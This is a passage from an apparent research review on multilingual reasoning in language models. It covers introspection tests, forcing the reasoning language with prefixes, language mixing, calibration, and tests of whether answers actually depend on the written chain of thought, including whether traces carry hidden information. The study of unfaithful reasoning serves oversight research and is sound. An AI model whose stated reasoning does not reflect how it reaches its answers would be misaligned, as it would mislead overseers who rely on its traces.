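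**Computing the directions.** Researchers should subtract a baseline in the same language as the concept. Suppose again that a hidden state is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part, and let $\bar z$ be the average concept part over many words. Subtracting a Swahili baseline from a Swahili word leaves only the concept, while an English baseline leaves a difference between languages as well:

$$(z_C + z_{\text{sw}}) - (\bar z + z_{\text{sw}}) = z_C - \bar z$$

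$$(z_C + z_{\text{sw}}) - (\bar z + z_{\text{en}}) = z_C - \bar z + (z_{\text{sw}} - z_{\text{en}})$$

With the second version, a model could detect that something is Swahili without detecting the concept. Injecting only the language difference would show how easily the model notices it. The words used for the concepts should also have one clear meaning in every language, unlike the French "avocat", which can mean "lawyer" or "avocado".

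Hidden states may be larger in some languages than in others, so the same injection could disturb the model more in one language than in another. The injection strength should therefore be a fixed fraction of the typical hidden-state size in the prompt language. Researchers should choose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, once for all languages together and once for each language. If they tuned them only in English, a low score in Swahili might just reflect a poor choice of layer.

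Native speakers should write at least four versions of the prompt in each language, including one that explains how introspection might work. Four versions and 50 concepts give 200 injection trials per combination, or 12,800 in total, about a fifth as many as Lederman and Mahowald ran on Qwen. The model's reasoning mode should be off, since the language of a reasoning trace would be a fourth variable.

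The concept injection should stop before the model answers. Otherwise, it could push the model to write the concept's name without having detected it. In one task, the model says whether it detected a concept and names it in the requested language. In another, it gives the number of the sentence where the injection occurred. Answering in digits mostly avoids having to find equivalent words for "yes" and "no" in each language. Human readers should check samples in every language for accuracy and for whether the model used the requested language.

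The table shows how to interpret a lower score in one language.

| Language that varies | Possible meaning of a lower score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model connects the internal change less well to a question in this language | Does the drop appear with every wording? |
| Concept | The direction is a poorer representation of the concept | Does adding it during ordinary writing make the model discuss the concept? |
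| Report | The model has trouble expressing what it detected | Does it still find the right sentence when it answers with a number? |

Each combination of prompt and report language also needs trials with no injection and trials with a random direction of the same size. Researchers should ask factual questions whose answer is "no" during some injections, and include the misleading prompts used by Singh and colleagues. These controls matter because a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose a model reports 40% of injections in both English and Swahili, with no false alarms in 200 English trials and 40 in 200 Swahili trials. The formula for d′ also applies here, with detections as hits. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so a standard correction adds 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each number of trials. With this correction, d′ is about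 2.6 in English and 0.6 in Swahili.

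## Making a reasoning model think in a chosen language

To measure how the thinking language affects calibration, researchers first have to control that language. They can do this with two simple methods that don't change the model's parameters.

One method is to add an instruction to the prompt. For a German question, Zhao and colleagues add the German for "Please always think in German". The other is a prefix, a short sentence that researchers place at the start of the trace, such as the German for "By request, I will begin to think in German". The model predicts each token from the text before it, so a trace that opens in German will probably continue in German. Papers call this method prompt hacking.

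### Compliance and accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tried both methods on eight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, always requesting the language of the question. They split each trace into sentences and measured compliance as the share of sentences in the requested language. The table shows some of their MMMLU results. R1-Llama-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

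| Model | Language | Compliance, instruction | Compliance, prefix | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | English | 96% | 96% | 77% | 71% |
| | German | 1% | 89% | 74% | 64% |
| | Swahili | 2% | 96% | 48% | 24% |
| | Yoruba | 7% | 91% | 42% | 20% |
| R1-Llama-70B | English | 95% | 95% | 84% | 86% |
| | Spanish | 9% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| | Bengali | 1% | 91% | 51% | 62% |
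| | Swahili | 6% | 90% | 63% | 62% |

The prefix made Qwen3-14B think in Swahili, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among four options. The prefix itself may have caused some of that loss, because accuracy in English also fell, by 6 points, even though the traces were in English under both methods. Across all eight models, though, English accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average, far too little to explain a 24-point drop.

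The prefix did not always lower accuracy. R1-Llama-70B's accuracy rose with it in eight of the 14 languages besides English, including by 11 points in Bengali. But the model's Bengali accuracy under the instruction was oddly low, since the much smaller Qwen3-14B answered 69% of the Bengali questions correctly under the same instruction. Neither model wrote more than about 1% of its sentences in Bengali, so something other than the thinking language may have lowered R1-Llama-70B's accuracy, such as unfinished or unreadable answers, and the prefix may have fixed that.

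Qi and colleagues used harder questions and also requested thinking languages that differed from the question's. They tested six models on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and MGSM in 11 languages, and counted how many traces were in the requested language. These are the averages for the two largest models:

| Model | Questions | Matching, instruction | Matching, prefix | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefix |
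|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| | GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| | MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| | GPQA | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| | MGSM | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test. The exception, R1-Qwen-32B on MGSM, already complied with the instruction 94% of the time, so the prefix had little to change. On AIME, this model did best when it thought in English, whatever the language of the question. It nearly always thought in Russian when told to, but rarely in French or Japanese.

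Other studies found smaller drops in performance. *MET* (2026) found that forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its scores on moral questions by 2.17 points on average. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which uses variations of the MGSM problems, found larger drops in low-resource languages and no significant drop in Chinese. Scores in Twi, a language of Ghana, did not drop significantly either, probably because the models did so badly in it under both conditions.

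Reasoning in English can also cause errors, because models sometimes mistranslate the question and then solve the wrong problem (*The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, 2025). They could probably avoid these errors by reasoning in the original language. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that for 3% to 9% of MGSM problems, depending on the language, Qwen3-4B succeeded when it reasoned in that language but failed when it reasoned in English. Some of these successes may be luck, since a second attempt in English would also solve a few problems that the first missed.

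Ye and colleagues trained models to think in a chosen language. They had each model translate 200 of its own traces into 30 languages, then fine-tuned it on the translations, with a marker at the start of each trace naming the language. Qwen3-4B then thought in Swahili on 99.6% of Swahili problems, but gave its final answer in Swahili on only 24%. An experiment on calibration would therefore have to check the answer language separately.

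In a second stage, the researchers trained models to choose whichever language had worked better on similar questions. For Qwen3-4B, this added 1.1 points on MGSM and 4.4 on a test about food customs around the world. The gain on cultural questions is consistent with Xue and colleagues' results for questions about one country.

### Swapping traces between languages

A low score with Swahili reasoning could mean that the model reasons badly in Swahili. It could also mean that the reasoning is sound but the model makes poor use of it when choosing an answer. To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues moved traces between languages:

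1. The model solves the same MGSM problem in, say, Chinese and Telugu, with a prefix keeping each trace in the language of the question.
2. The researchers show it the Chinese problem again, but with the Telugu trace in place of its own.
3. The model gives a final answer without reasoning any further.

They did this for every pair of languages. The table gives results for R1-Qwen-14B.

| Question | Trace | Accuracy |
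|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 88% |
| Chinese | Telugu | 40% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 28% |
| Telugu | Chinese | 87% |
| Swahili | Swahili | 26% |
| English | Swahili | 33% |

With a Chinese trace, the model did almost as well on Telugu questions as on Chinese ones. It could have copied the result, which a complete trace usually contains, so this does not show that it understood the Telugu. The other swaps show that the question's language matters too. Telugu traces led to more right answers when the question was in Chinese, and Swahili traces did slightly better with English questions. A model that can read the question well may sometimes recover from a poor trace.

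Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the same problems stayed solved after a swap. If $C_l$ is the set of problems the model solves in language $l$ with its own traces, and $C_{l' \to l}$ the set it solves with traces from language $l'$, their measure is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{|C_l \cap C_{l' \to l}|}{|C_l \cup C_{l' \to l}|}$$

Consistency was higher between similar languages, such as English and German, than between distant ones. But differences in accuracy limit it. When Telugu accuracy rises from 28% to 87%, consistency can't exceed 28/87, or 0.32, even if the model still solves every problem it solved before. A low value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons differently in the two languages.

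The most informative version of the experiment used Google Translate to turn the traces into English before swapping them. The translated Swahili and Telugu traces usually led to more correct answers than the originals. If the translation preserved the reasoning, the model must have been better able to use it in English. But translated traces from low-resource languages still led to fewer correct answers than those from high-resource languages, so much of the problem lay in the reasoning itself.

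For English questions, we can write the gap between English and Swahili traces as

$$a_{\text{en}} - a_{\text{sw}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{en}} - a_{\text{sw}\to\text{en}})}_{\text{quality of the reasoning}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{sw}\to\text{en}} - a_{\text{sw}})}_{\text{ability to use it}}$$

where $a_{\text{sw}\to\text{en}}$ is the accuracy with translated Swahili traces. R1-Qwen-14B scored 84% with English traces and 33% with Swahili ones. Suppose, to invent a figure, that translation raised the 33% to 45%. Then 39 points of the 51-point gap would come from worse reasoning and 12 from difficulty using it.

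The split is only approximate, because a translation system can tidy up garbled Swahili as well as introduce mistakes. A useful check would be to translate good English traces into Swahili. If the model then gave fewer right answers, and translation errors were ruled out, that would show it has trouble using Swahili reasoning.

### When models mix languages

A model that mostly reasons in the requested language may still switch languages within a trace, which researchers call language mixing or code-switching. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English on a set of maths problems, ignoring formulas. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, mixed languages on 77.4% of the problems in Chinese and 0.6% of those in English.

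Most of this mixing was light. On the Chinese problems, the model switched languages about seven times per problem, but only 4.3% of its tokens were not in Chinese. It made many of these switches to use a technical term, such as "Pythagorean identity", or a stock phrase, such as "Final Answer". Sometimes the model changed language completely after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

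Li, Xin and colleagues attribute language mixing to reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, whatever language the trace is in. Results from the Qwen models support this, since a related model without that training mixed languages on only 8.8% of the Chinese problems. The results from DeepSeek's models fit less well. DeepSeek-R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, yet it mixed languages on 27.1% of the problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero, which had no such reward. This contradicts DeepSeek's account, and the researchers suspect the difference arose because they always chose the most probable token. Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 were also trained with a reward against mixing, according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*.

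Models mix languages more on harder questions. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) measured mixing as the entropy of the languages in a trace, which is 0 if every line is in the same language. For R1-Llama-70B, the average rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Mixing was also more common in science and mathematics than in other subjects, and for questions in languages other than English and Chinese.

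Wang and colleagues link this to the middle layers. As logic puzzles in Hindi got harder, the logit lens showed more Latin script in those layers, and the traces also contained more of it. Across difficulty levels, the correlations between the two were 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi. But there were only seven levels, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty would be highly correlated. The result is consistent with models switching to the language they handle best, but it doesn't show that the middle layers cause the switch.

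### Does suppressing the mixing cost accuracy?

Researchers can prevent language mixing by setting the probability of every token from the unwanted language to zero. When Li, Xin and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese this way on Chinese questions, its accuracy on the maths set fell by 5.6 points. But it did better on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam. The researchers suggest that the model had seen more problems of this kind in Chinese, so switching to English put it at a disadvantage.

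Wang and colleagues controlled the script in the same way. On logic puzzles in English, French and Chinese, restricting the trace to the question's script made little difference. On puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the question's script gave the lowest accuracy, and forcing the trace into Latin or Chinese characters helped. For Hindi, Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to the unrestricted model. That gain comes from moving the reasoning into a stronger language, so it is weak evidence on whether mixing languages is good or bad. Script is also a crude control, since Latin characters allow French as well as English.

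Two studies seem to disagree about the effect of mixing languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), models' performance fell by about 11% when people mixed languages in the question, but the drop was smaller when the mixing was denser. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave models questions in a single language and studied the mixing in their reasoning traces. Frequent switching was not significantly linked to accuracy in a first set of 7,000 traces, but was associated with slightly more wrong answers in a second set of about 80,000.

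These results are compatible because the model is given a mixed-language question but produces a mixed-language trace itself, perhaps because it is struggling. The studies conflict more directly on how often traces mix languages. Lin and Jurgens report that the other study found traces consistently in English, while their own, which covered a wider range of models and tasks, found many mixed ones. Questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to traces mostly in Chinese.

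In the larger set, the main language of the trace mattered more than how often it switched. Traces mainly in English were more likely to lead to a right answer than traces mainly in the language of the question, with a coefficient of 0.43 in log-odds. If the latter were right half the time, the former would be right

$$\frac{e^{0.43}}{1+e^{0.43}} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. This is an association. Lin and Jurgens adjust for the model and the question, but a model may also be more likely to stay in English on a question it understands.

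They then fine-tuned three models. Training on examples of reasoning hardly changed how the models mixed languages, whether the examples were in English, the local language or a mixture. Training the models to translate ordinary sentences into English changed the mixing and raised reasoning accuracy in low-resource languages by 1.7 points. This also suggests that understanding the question is part of the difficulty.

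### Has anyone tested the effect on calibration?

No published study appears to have measured calibration while changing only the thinking language. Zhao et al. and Qi et al. change the thinking language but measure accuracy. Yeom et al. and Kale measure calibration but don't control the thinking language.

*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) is closely related, but it varies the language of the text the model reads rather than the language it reasons in. Mitra and Agrawal gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both, and had them choose an option immediately, with no reasoning trace. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results for Urdu and Yoruba, the two languages they class as low-resource.

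| Test | Text | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Original language | 46.0% | 9.4% |
| | English | 85.4% | 6.5% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Original language | 28.6% | 12.8% |
| | English | 35.9% | 18.2% |

English text made the model more accurate on both tests. Calibration improved on Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, but got worse on the harder exam questions of MMLU-ProX-Lite. Switching to English reasoning might likewise raise accuracy without making confidence more reliable.

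Mitra and Agrawal also tried a prompt that has the model reason in the original language, then in English, and then reconcile the two. On Belebele, this raised Qwen's accuracy in Urdu and Yoruba to 83.6%, with an ECE of 8.4%. But the prompt also supplies an English translation and adds reasoning where there was none, so the result can't be attributed to the language of reasoning.

Two findings suggest that the reasoning language could affect calibration. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that certain phrases in a trace make models overconfident, and that suppressing them improves calibration. Equivalent phrases in Swahili may be rarer or have a weaker effect. The length of the trace may also matter. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that models became more overconfident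 when allowed to reason for longer. However, those models were judging how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, which is a different task from judging their own answers.

The closest existing design comes from research on moral judgment. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models dilemmas in English and Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, in all four combinations. Changing the reasoning language shifted the share of verdicts against the narrator by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma. However, the instruction described the model as "a native Chinese speaker", and this persona could also have affected the verdicts, so a test of calibration should use a neutral prefix.

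### The missing comparison

The basic experiment would keep the question in Swahili and the self-check in English, and use a prefix to make the model think in either English or Swahili. Both conditions need a prefix, since the prefix alone may affect accuracy. The questions would be multiple-choice, so that the model only has to give a letter, which is the same in every language.

The main difficulty is that a change in accuracy can itself change calibration. If Qwen3-14B's confidence stayed at the same high level, its drop from 48% to 24% accuracy in Swahili would by itself raise ECE by 24 points. R1-Llama-70B would be better for the first test. Switching from the instruction to the prefix raised its compliance in Swahili from 6% to 90%, but its accuracy stayed almost the same (63% and 62%). A difference in its calibration would therefore be much harder to explain by a change in accuracy.

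A second experiment could hold the answer fixed. The researchers would take one English trace and its answer, translate the trace into Swahili, and ask the model how confident it is in that answer when shown each version. Accuracy would be identical by design, as in Yeom and colleagues' comparison of self-check languages. To measure the effect of translation itself, they could add a third version, translated into Swahili and back into English.

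Researchers should record the model's confidence before and after the reasoning trace, as in *CALIBER* (2026), a method that trains models to give both estimates. Before the model starts writing, its confidence should be the same whichever language it is about to think in. If its confidence already differs between languages, something other than the reasoning is responsible.

Researchers would also need to keep the traces that drift into another language. Because models mix languages more on hard questions, discarding those traces would leave an easier set of questions in one condition than in the other. Researchers should report results for all traces first, and then for the questions on which the model kept to the chosen language in both conditions. As in the Marathi tests, a fixed token limit could affect one language more than the other, so the limit should be high enough for almost every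 trace to finish.

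## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A prefix can make a model write its trace in Swahili, but the model may not use what it writes, because it may already have settled on an answer when the trace begins. Researchers test a model's reliance on its trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several such alterations in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In October 2026, Resck and colleagues used versions of them to study whether this reliance varies with a language's resource level.

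### Altering traces in eight languages

Resck and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B on 1,347 MMMLU questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Of these questions, 771 test knowledge of medicine, world religions and global facts, and 576 test reasoning in mathematics and formal logic. Each prompt was in the language of the question, and the reply began with a translation of "Let's think step by step". The language of the question and the requested thinking language therefore changed together.

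The researchers altered each trace in four ways:

- They kept only the first third.
- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, replace one word with its opposite.
- They had the larger model paraphrase the first three quarters, and the original model then completed the trace.

Lanham and colleagues had used paraphrasing to test whether a trace's exact wording carries hidden information. That test only works if the paraphrase keeps the same meaning. The new paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did, so Resck and colleagues treat paraphrasing as another way of damaging the trace.

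### Measuring the change

After each alteration, the researchers measured the probability the model still gave to its original answer. If that probability was $z$ with the original trace and $z'$ with the altered one, their main measure is

$$\Delta \log p = \log z - \log z'$$

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.90. After one word in its trace changes, the probability of A falls to 0.30. Then

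$$\Delta \log p = \ln 0.90 - \ln 0.30 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

The logarithm makes the measure depend on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.20 both count as 1.10. Subtraction would give 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The difference matters here because the models gave their answers an average probability of 0.99 in English and 0.93 in Yoruba, and a lower starting probability has less room to fall.

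### Knowledge questions and the Reliance Hypothesis

On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake lowered the log-probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba by more than 0.01. A drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.89 is enough to meet that threshold. Far fewer answers changed to another option. On the questions about world religions, for example, 2% changed in English and about 10% in Yoruba.

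On knowledge questions, the average drop in log-probability after a one-word mistake in the reasoning trace grew by 0.16 for every tenfold decrease in the amount of text available in a language, but reasoning questions showed no such trend. Replacing the trace with dots gave a similar contrast, as did paraphrasing it. When only the first third of the trace was kept, the drop on knowledge questions did not grow significantly as available text decreased, and the drop on reasoning questions was larger in high-resource languages.

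The contrast also appears when the same questions are compared across languages. Among knowledge questions to which a model gave usable answers in both languages, the one-word mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

Resck and colleagues explain this with what they call the Reliance Hypothesis. A model can ignore a mistake in its trace if it can recall the answer, but otherwise it has to use what it wrote. Models know less in lower-resource languages, so they should rely on their traces more often there. This should happen mainly on questions that recall could have settled, because a calculation has to be worked out in any language.

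In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related difference between easy and hard questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Probes could predict the final answer from the hidden states well before it appeared in the trace, especially on easy recall questions. Stopping the trace once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on those questions and 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy. This supports the idea that models depend less on their traces when they can recall the answer, but it doesn't show that a language's resource level has the same effect.

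### More answers affected, not larger effects

A higher average drop could mean that mistakes affect more answers, or that they affect each answer more strongly. Resck and colleagues separate the two:

$$\text{average reliance} \approx \text{rate} \times \text{magnitude}$$

The rate is the share of answers that move, and the magnitude is the average drop among those that do. If the magnitude were 4 in both English and Yoruba, the measured rates would give an average reliance of 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 in English and 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 in Yoruba. The difference of 1.24 is close to the 1.2 the researchers observed. On knowledge questions, they found that the rate changed with resource level but the magnitude did not change significantly.

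On reasoning questions, mistakes also affected a larger share of answers as the language's resource level fell, with the fitted line rising by about 16 percentage points from English to Yoruba. But the effect on each affected answer was smaller on average, so the overall average stayed flat.

A rise in the rate could also have a mechanical cause, since the same change in logits has less effect on a probability that is already close to 1. For example, a model choosing between two options in English might favor its answer by 10 logits. If a mistake cuts that lead to 8, the probability stays above 0.999 and the answer doesn't count as moved. In Yoruba, the lead might be only 3. The same mistake would cut it to 1 and lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, which would count.

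One check suggests that differences in confidence explain little of the average drop. When Resck and colleagues compared answers with similar confidence, the trend on knowledge questions weakened only from 0.16 to 0.14 per tenfold decrease. They did not repeat the check for the rate, so differences in confidence could still explain part of the gap between 4% and 35%.

### Why confidence predicts reliance only between languages

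If models rely on their traces when they don't know the answer, less confident answers should depend on the trace more. This pattern appeared between languages but not within them. On knowledge questions with a one-word mistake, the correlation between a language's average confidence and its average reliance on the trace was −0.97. Within a language, the correlation between an answer's confidence and its reliance on the trace was −0.01.

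This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups disappears or reverses inside them. An invented example shows how it can happen:

| Language | Confidence in the answer | Average drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| English | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Yoruba | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba | 0.85 | 1.3 |

On average, Yoruba answers are less confident and rely more on the trace. But within each language, less confident answers don't rely on it more than confident ones do, so a developer couldn't use low confidence to tell which Yoruba answers depended on the trace.

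Resck and colleagues say they would expect this if the cause is a lack of knowledge in the language as a whole. That explanation is incomplete, because models know some facts and not others in every language. If missing knowledge is the cause, then even in English a model should rely more on its written reasoning when a question is about facts it can't recall.

This pattern may not have appeared because Resck and colleagues measured confidence after the model had written its trace. A model that can't recall an answer can settle on one while writing the trace and then give it a probability of 0.99. The model's confidence before the trace, or whether it answers correctly without one, would be a better measure of recall. It would count heavily against the hypothesis if answers the model could not give without a trace were no more sensitive to mistakes than its other answers.

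Confidence also doesn't explain the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions. It fell with resource level at almost the same rate on both, but reliance rose clearly only on knowledge questions.

### Missing outputs and stricter tests

The researchers could use an output only if it contained both a trace and an answer in the requested format. In English, 97% of outputs did, compared with 60% in Swahili and 35% in Yoruba. The Yoruba share was 69% for Qwen, 53% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 4% for Aya. The usable Yoruba answers may therefore be atypical.

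The main analysis gives each model equal weight within a subject, so Aya's roughly 54 usable Yoruba answers count about as much as Qwen's 930. Aya also showed the largest difference between knowledge and reasoning questions. Qwen had the most usable answers, and its reliance on the written reasoning for knowledge questions did not rise as the language's resource level fell.

Swahili and Yoruba also account for most of the range in resource level. Among the other six languages, the one with the most text has about 300 times as much as the one with the least, while English has about 66 million times as much as Yoruba. Adding languages with resource levels between those of Bengali and Yoruba would make the trend less dependent on Swahili and Yoruba.

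The table shows how the result for one-word mistakes changed in stricter subsets. Each figure is the change in average reliance for a tenfold increase in text, so a negative number means more reliance in lower-resource languages.

| Data | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable answers | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Correct answers only | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
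| Edits that changed a single word | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Groups with at least 30 answers | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The difference never changed direction, but it was no longer statistically significant in the last three rows. The trend on knowledge questions remained significant except among correct answers.

We include the third row because many of the "one-word" mistakes changed more than one word. The larger model followed the instruction in 67% of English traces and about half of Bengali and Swahili traces. Some of its Swahili edits rewrote or shortened much of the trace. The headline figures of 4% and 35% include all these edits.

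Replacing the trace with dots avoids this problem, and with that method the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was significant in 19 of 21 checks. But the difference can persist even if reliance on the trace doesn't clearly rise for knowledge questions. With only Gemma and Qwen included, the trend for those questions was close to zero (−0.01). The evidence that resource level affects the two kinds of question differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that reliance rises substantially for knowledge questions.

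### The problem of wrong answers

Only 31% of the usable Yoruba answers were right, compared with 67% in English. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) showed that low accuracy can distort a simpler test of reliance, which counts how often a model chooses the same letter with and without a trace. Weak models often chose the same letter both times, largely because of a preference for certain letters, and this made them seem to ignore their traces.

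To correct for that preference, Bentham and colleagues divided the score by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$), which made them doubt that it measures faithfulness. Part of the correlation may come from the correction itself. With four options, a model that always answers correctly chooses the same letter only about a quarter of the time, because the correct option moves, so dividing by 0.25 quadruples its score.

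A preference for one answer letter would make a model seem to rely less on its trace than it does, so it could hide reliance in Yoruba but could not create a false appearance of it. Resck and colleagues also measure changes in probability, which are a more sensitive measure than changes in the letter chosen.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic measures of faithfulness with human annotations. The measures distinguished faithful traces from unfaithful ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67 when the answer was right, but none was detectably better than chance when it was wrong. If this also applies to Yoruba, reliance measures are least informative about faithfulness in the language where models make the most mistakes.

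### Shortened and corrupted maths traces

Zhao and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models with MGSM problems, using a prefix to keep each trace in the problem's language. In one test they removed the first, middle or last third of the trace, and in the other they changed a number in its last sentence. The table shows results for R1-Qwen-32B, with each loss as a share of the problems it solved with the original traces.

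| Language | Loss after removing the last third | Loss after changing a number | Answers that repeat the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| German | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Chinese | 16% | 71% | 59% |
| Thai | 25% | 75% | 61% |
| Swahili | 43% | 73% | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. For this model, the results of changing a number in the trace support that conclusion, but the results of removing the last third do not, because English falls in the middle of the range. Reliance on the trace also doesn't closely follow a language's resource level, since the model repeated the wrong number about as often in Chinese as in Swahili.

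The effect of language also varies between models. English had the outright lowest rate of repeated errors in only two of the eight models, R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B. The 7-billion-parameter version repeated the wrong number in 56% of English answers, compared with 46% in French and 53% in Swahili. Its Swahili results mean little because it solved only about 5% of the problems with unaltered traces, so altering them could not make many right answers wrong.

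Repeating the last number is also a narrow form of reliance on the written reasoning. A model could copy the number without following the earlier steps, and it might do this less often in English because it is better at detecting contradictions between the number and those steps in that language.

Qwen3-14B behaved differently. In English, removing the last third of the trace eliminated 79% of its right answers, but changing the final number eliminated only 18%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models had memorized the answers from training data, but then Qwen3-14B should also have answered correctly from a shortened trace. The right result may instead have appeared more than once near the end, so the model could recover it when only the last sentence was wrong.

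### Answers formed before they are written

In latent reasoning, a model solves a problem before its trace states the result. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, first released in January 2026, measured this in 11 languages. The researchers had models write full traces, then cut the traces off at regular points and asked the models to answer immediately.

Let $r$ be the fraction of the trace the model can see. At each $r$, $a(r)$ is the share of problems it answers correctly, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct cases in which the right number has already appeared in the visible text. The latent reasoning score is

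$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

The score is high if a model answers many problems correctly before the result appears. Suppose it gets 20% right with no trace, 60% with half and 90% with all of it. The right number is visible in none of the correct cases at the start, 20% halfway through and all of them at the end. The quantity inside the integral is then 0.20, 0.48 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

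$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.20+0.48}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.48+0}{2} = 0.29$$

The table compares English with Swahili on MGSM and on the much harder AIME problems.

| Model | MGSM, English | MGSM, Swahili | AIME, English | AIME, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

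On easy problems, the models often reached the answer before writing it, especially in English. On hard problems they rarely did in either language.

The researchers interpret the lower Swahili scores as a sign that models depend more on a complete trace in Swahili. However, a model that solves fewer problems will have a lower score even if it forms its answers just as early. Dividing the score by the average accuracy over all the cut-off points partly corrects for this. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that accuracy was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili, which gives corrected scores of 0.71 and 0.79. So when the model was right on a partial trace, the answer was missing from the visible text about as often in Swahili as in English. A fairer test of dependence would take problems that a model eventually solves in both languages and compare how much of each trace it needs.

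The score can also be low because a model writes its answer early. Nemotron-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, often gave the right result in the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking it. On MGSM, its score was 0.11 in English and 0.18 in Swahili, although its average accuracy was 0.88 in English and 0.34 in Swahili.

Some early answers may have come from memory. To check, the researchers took MGSM problems that a model could solve without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each, which usually changed the correct answer. Without a trace, R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. It also solved more than 80% of the problems in each language after the researchers reworded them. These results suggest some memorisation, but not enough to explain most of the early answers.

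### Do these answers follow an English path?

The same study used the logit lens to measure how highly the right answer's first token ranked at each layer. For a given model, the ranking changed from layer to layer in much the same way in all 11 languages.

This suggests that the models form answers through similar stages in each language, but it can't show that they pass through English. The answers are numbers, written with the same digits in every language, so there was no English or Swahili word for the lens to detect.

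The case for an English-centred path rests on a second measurement, in which the researchers compared the hidden state at the end of each partial trace with the state at the same point in the English trace. States for high-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, were generally more similar to the English ones than states for Japanese, Swahili or Telugu. In German, similarity was high whether or not the model solved the problem, so it cannot be due only to both traces leading to the same right answer. In Thai, similarity was higher for solved problems.

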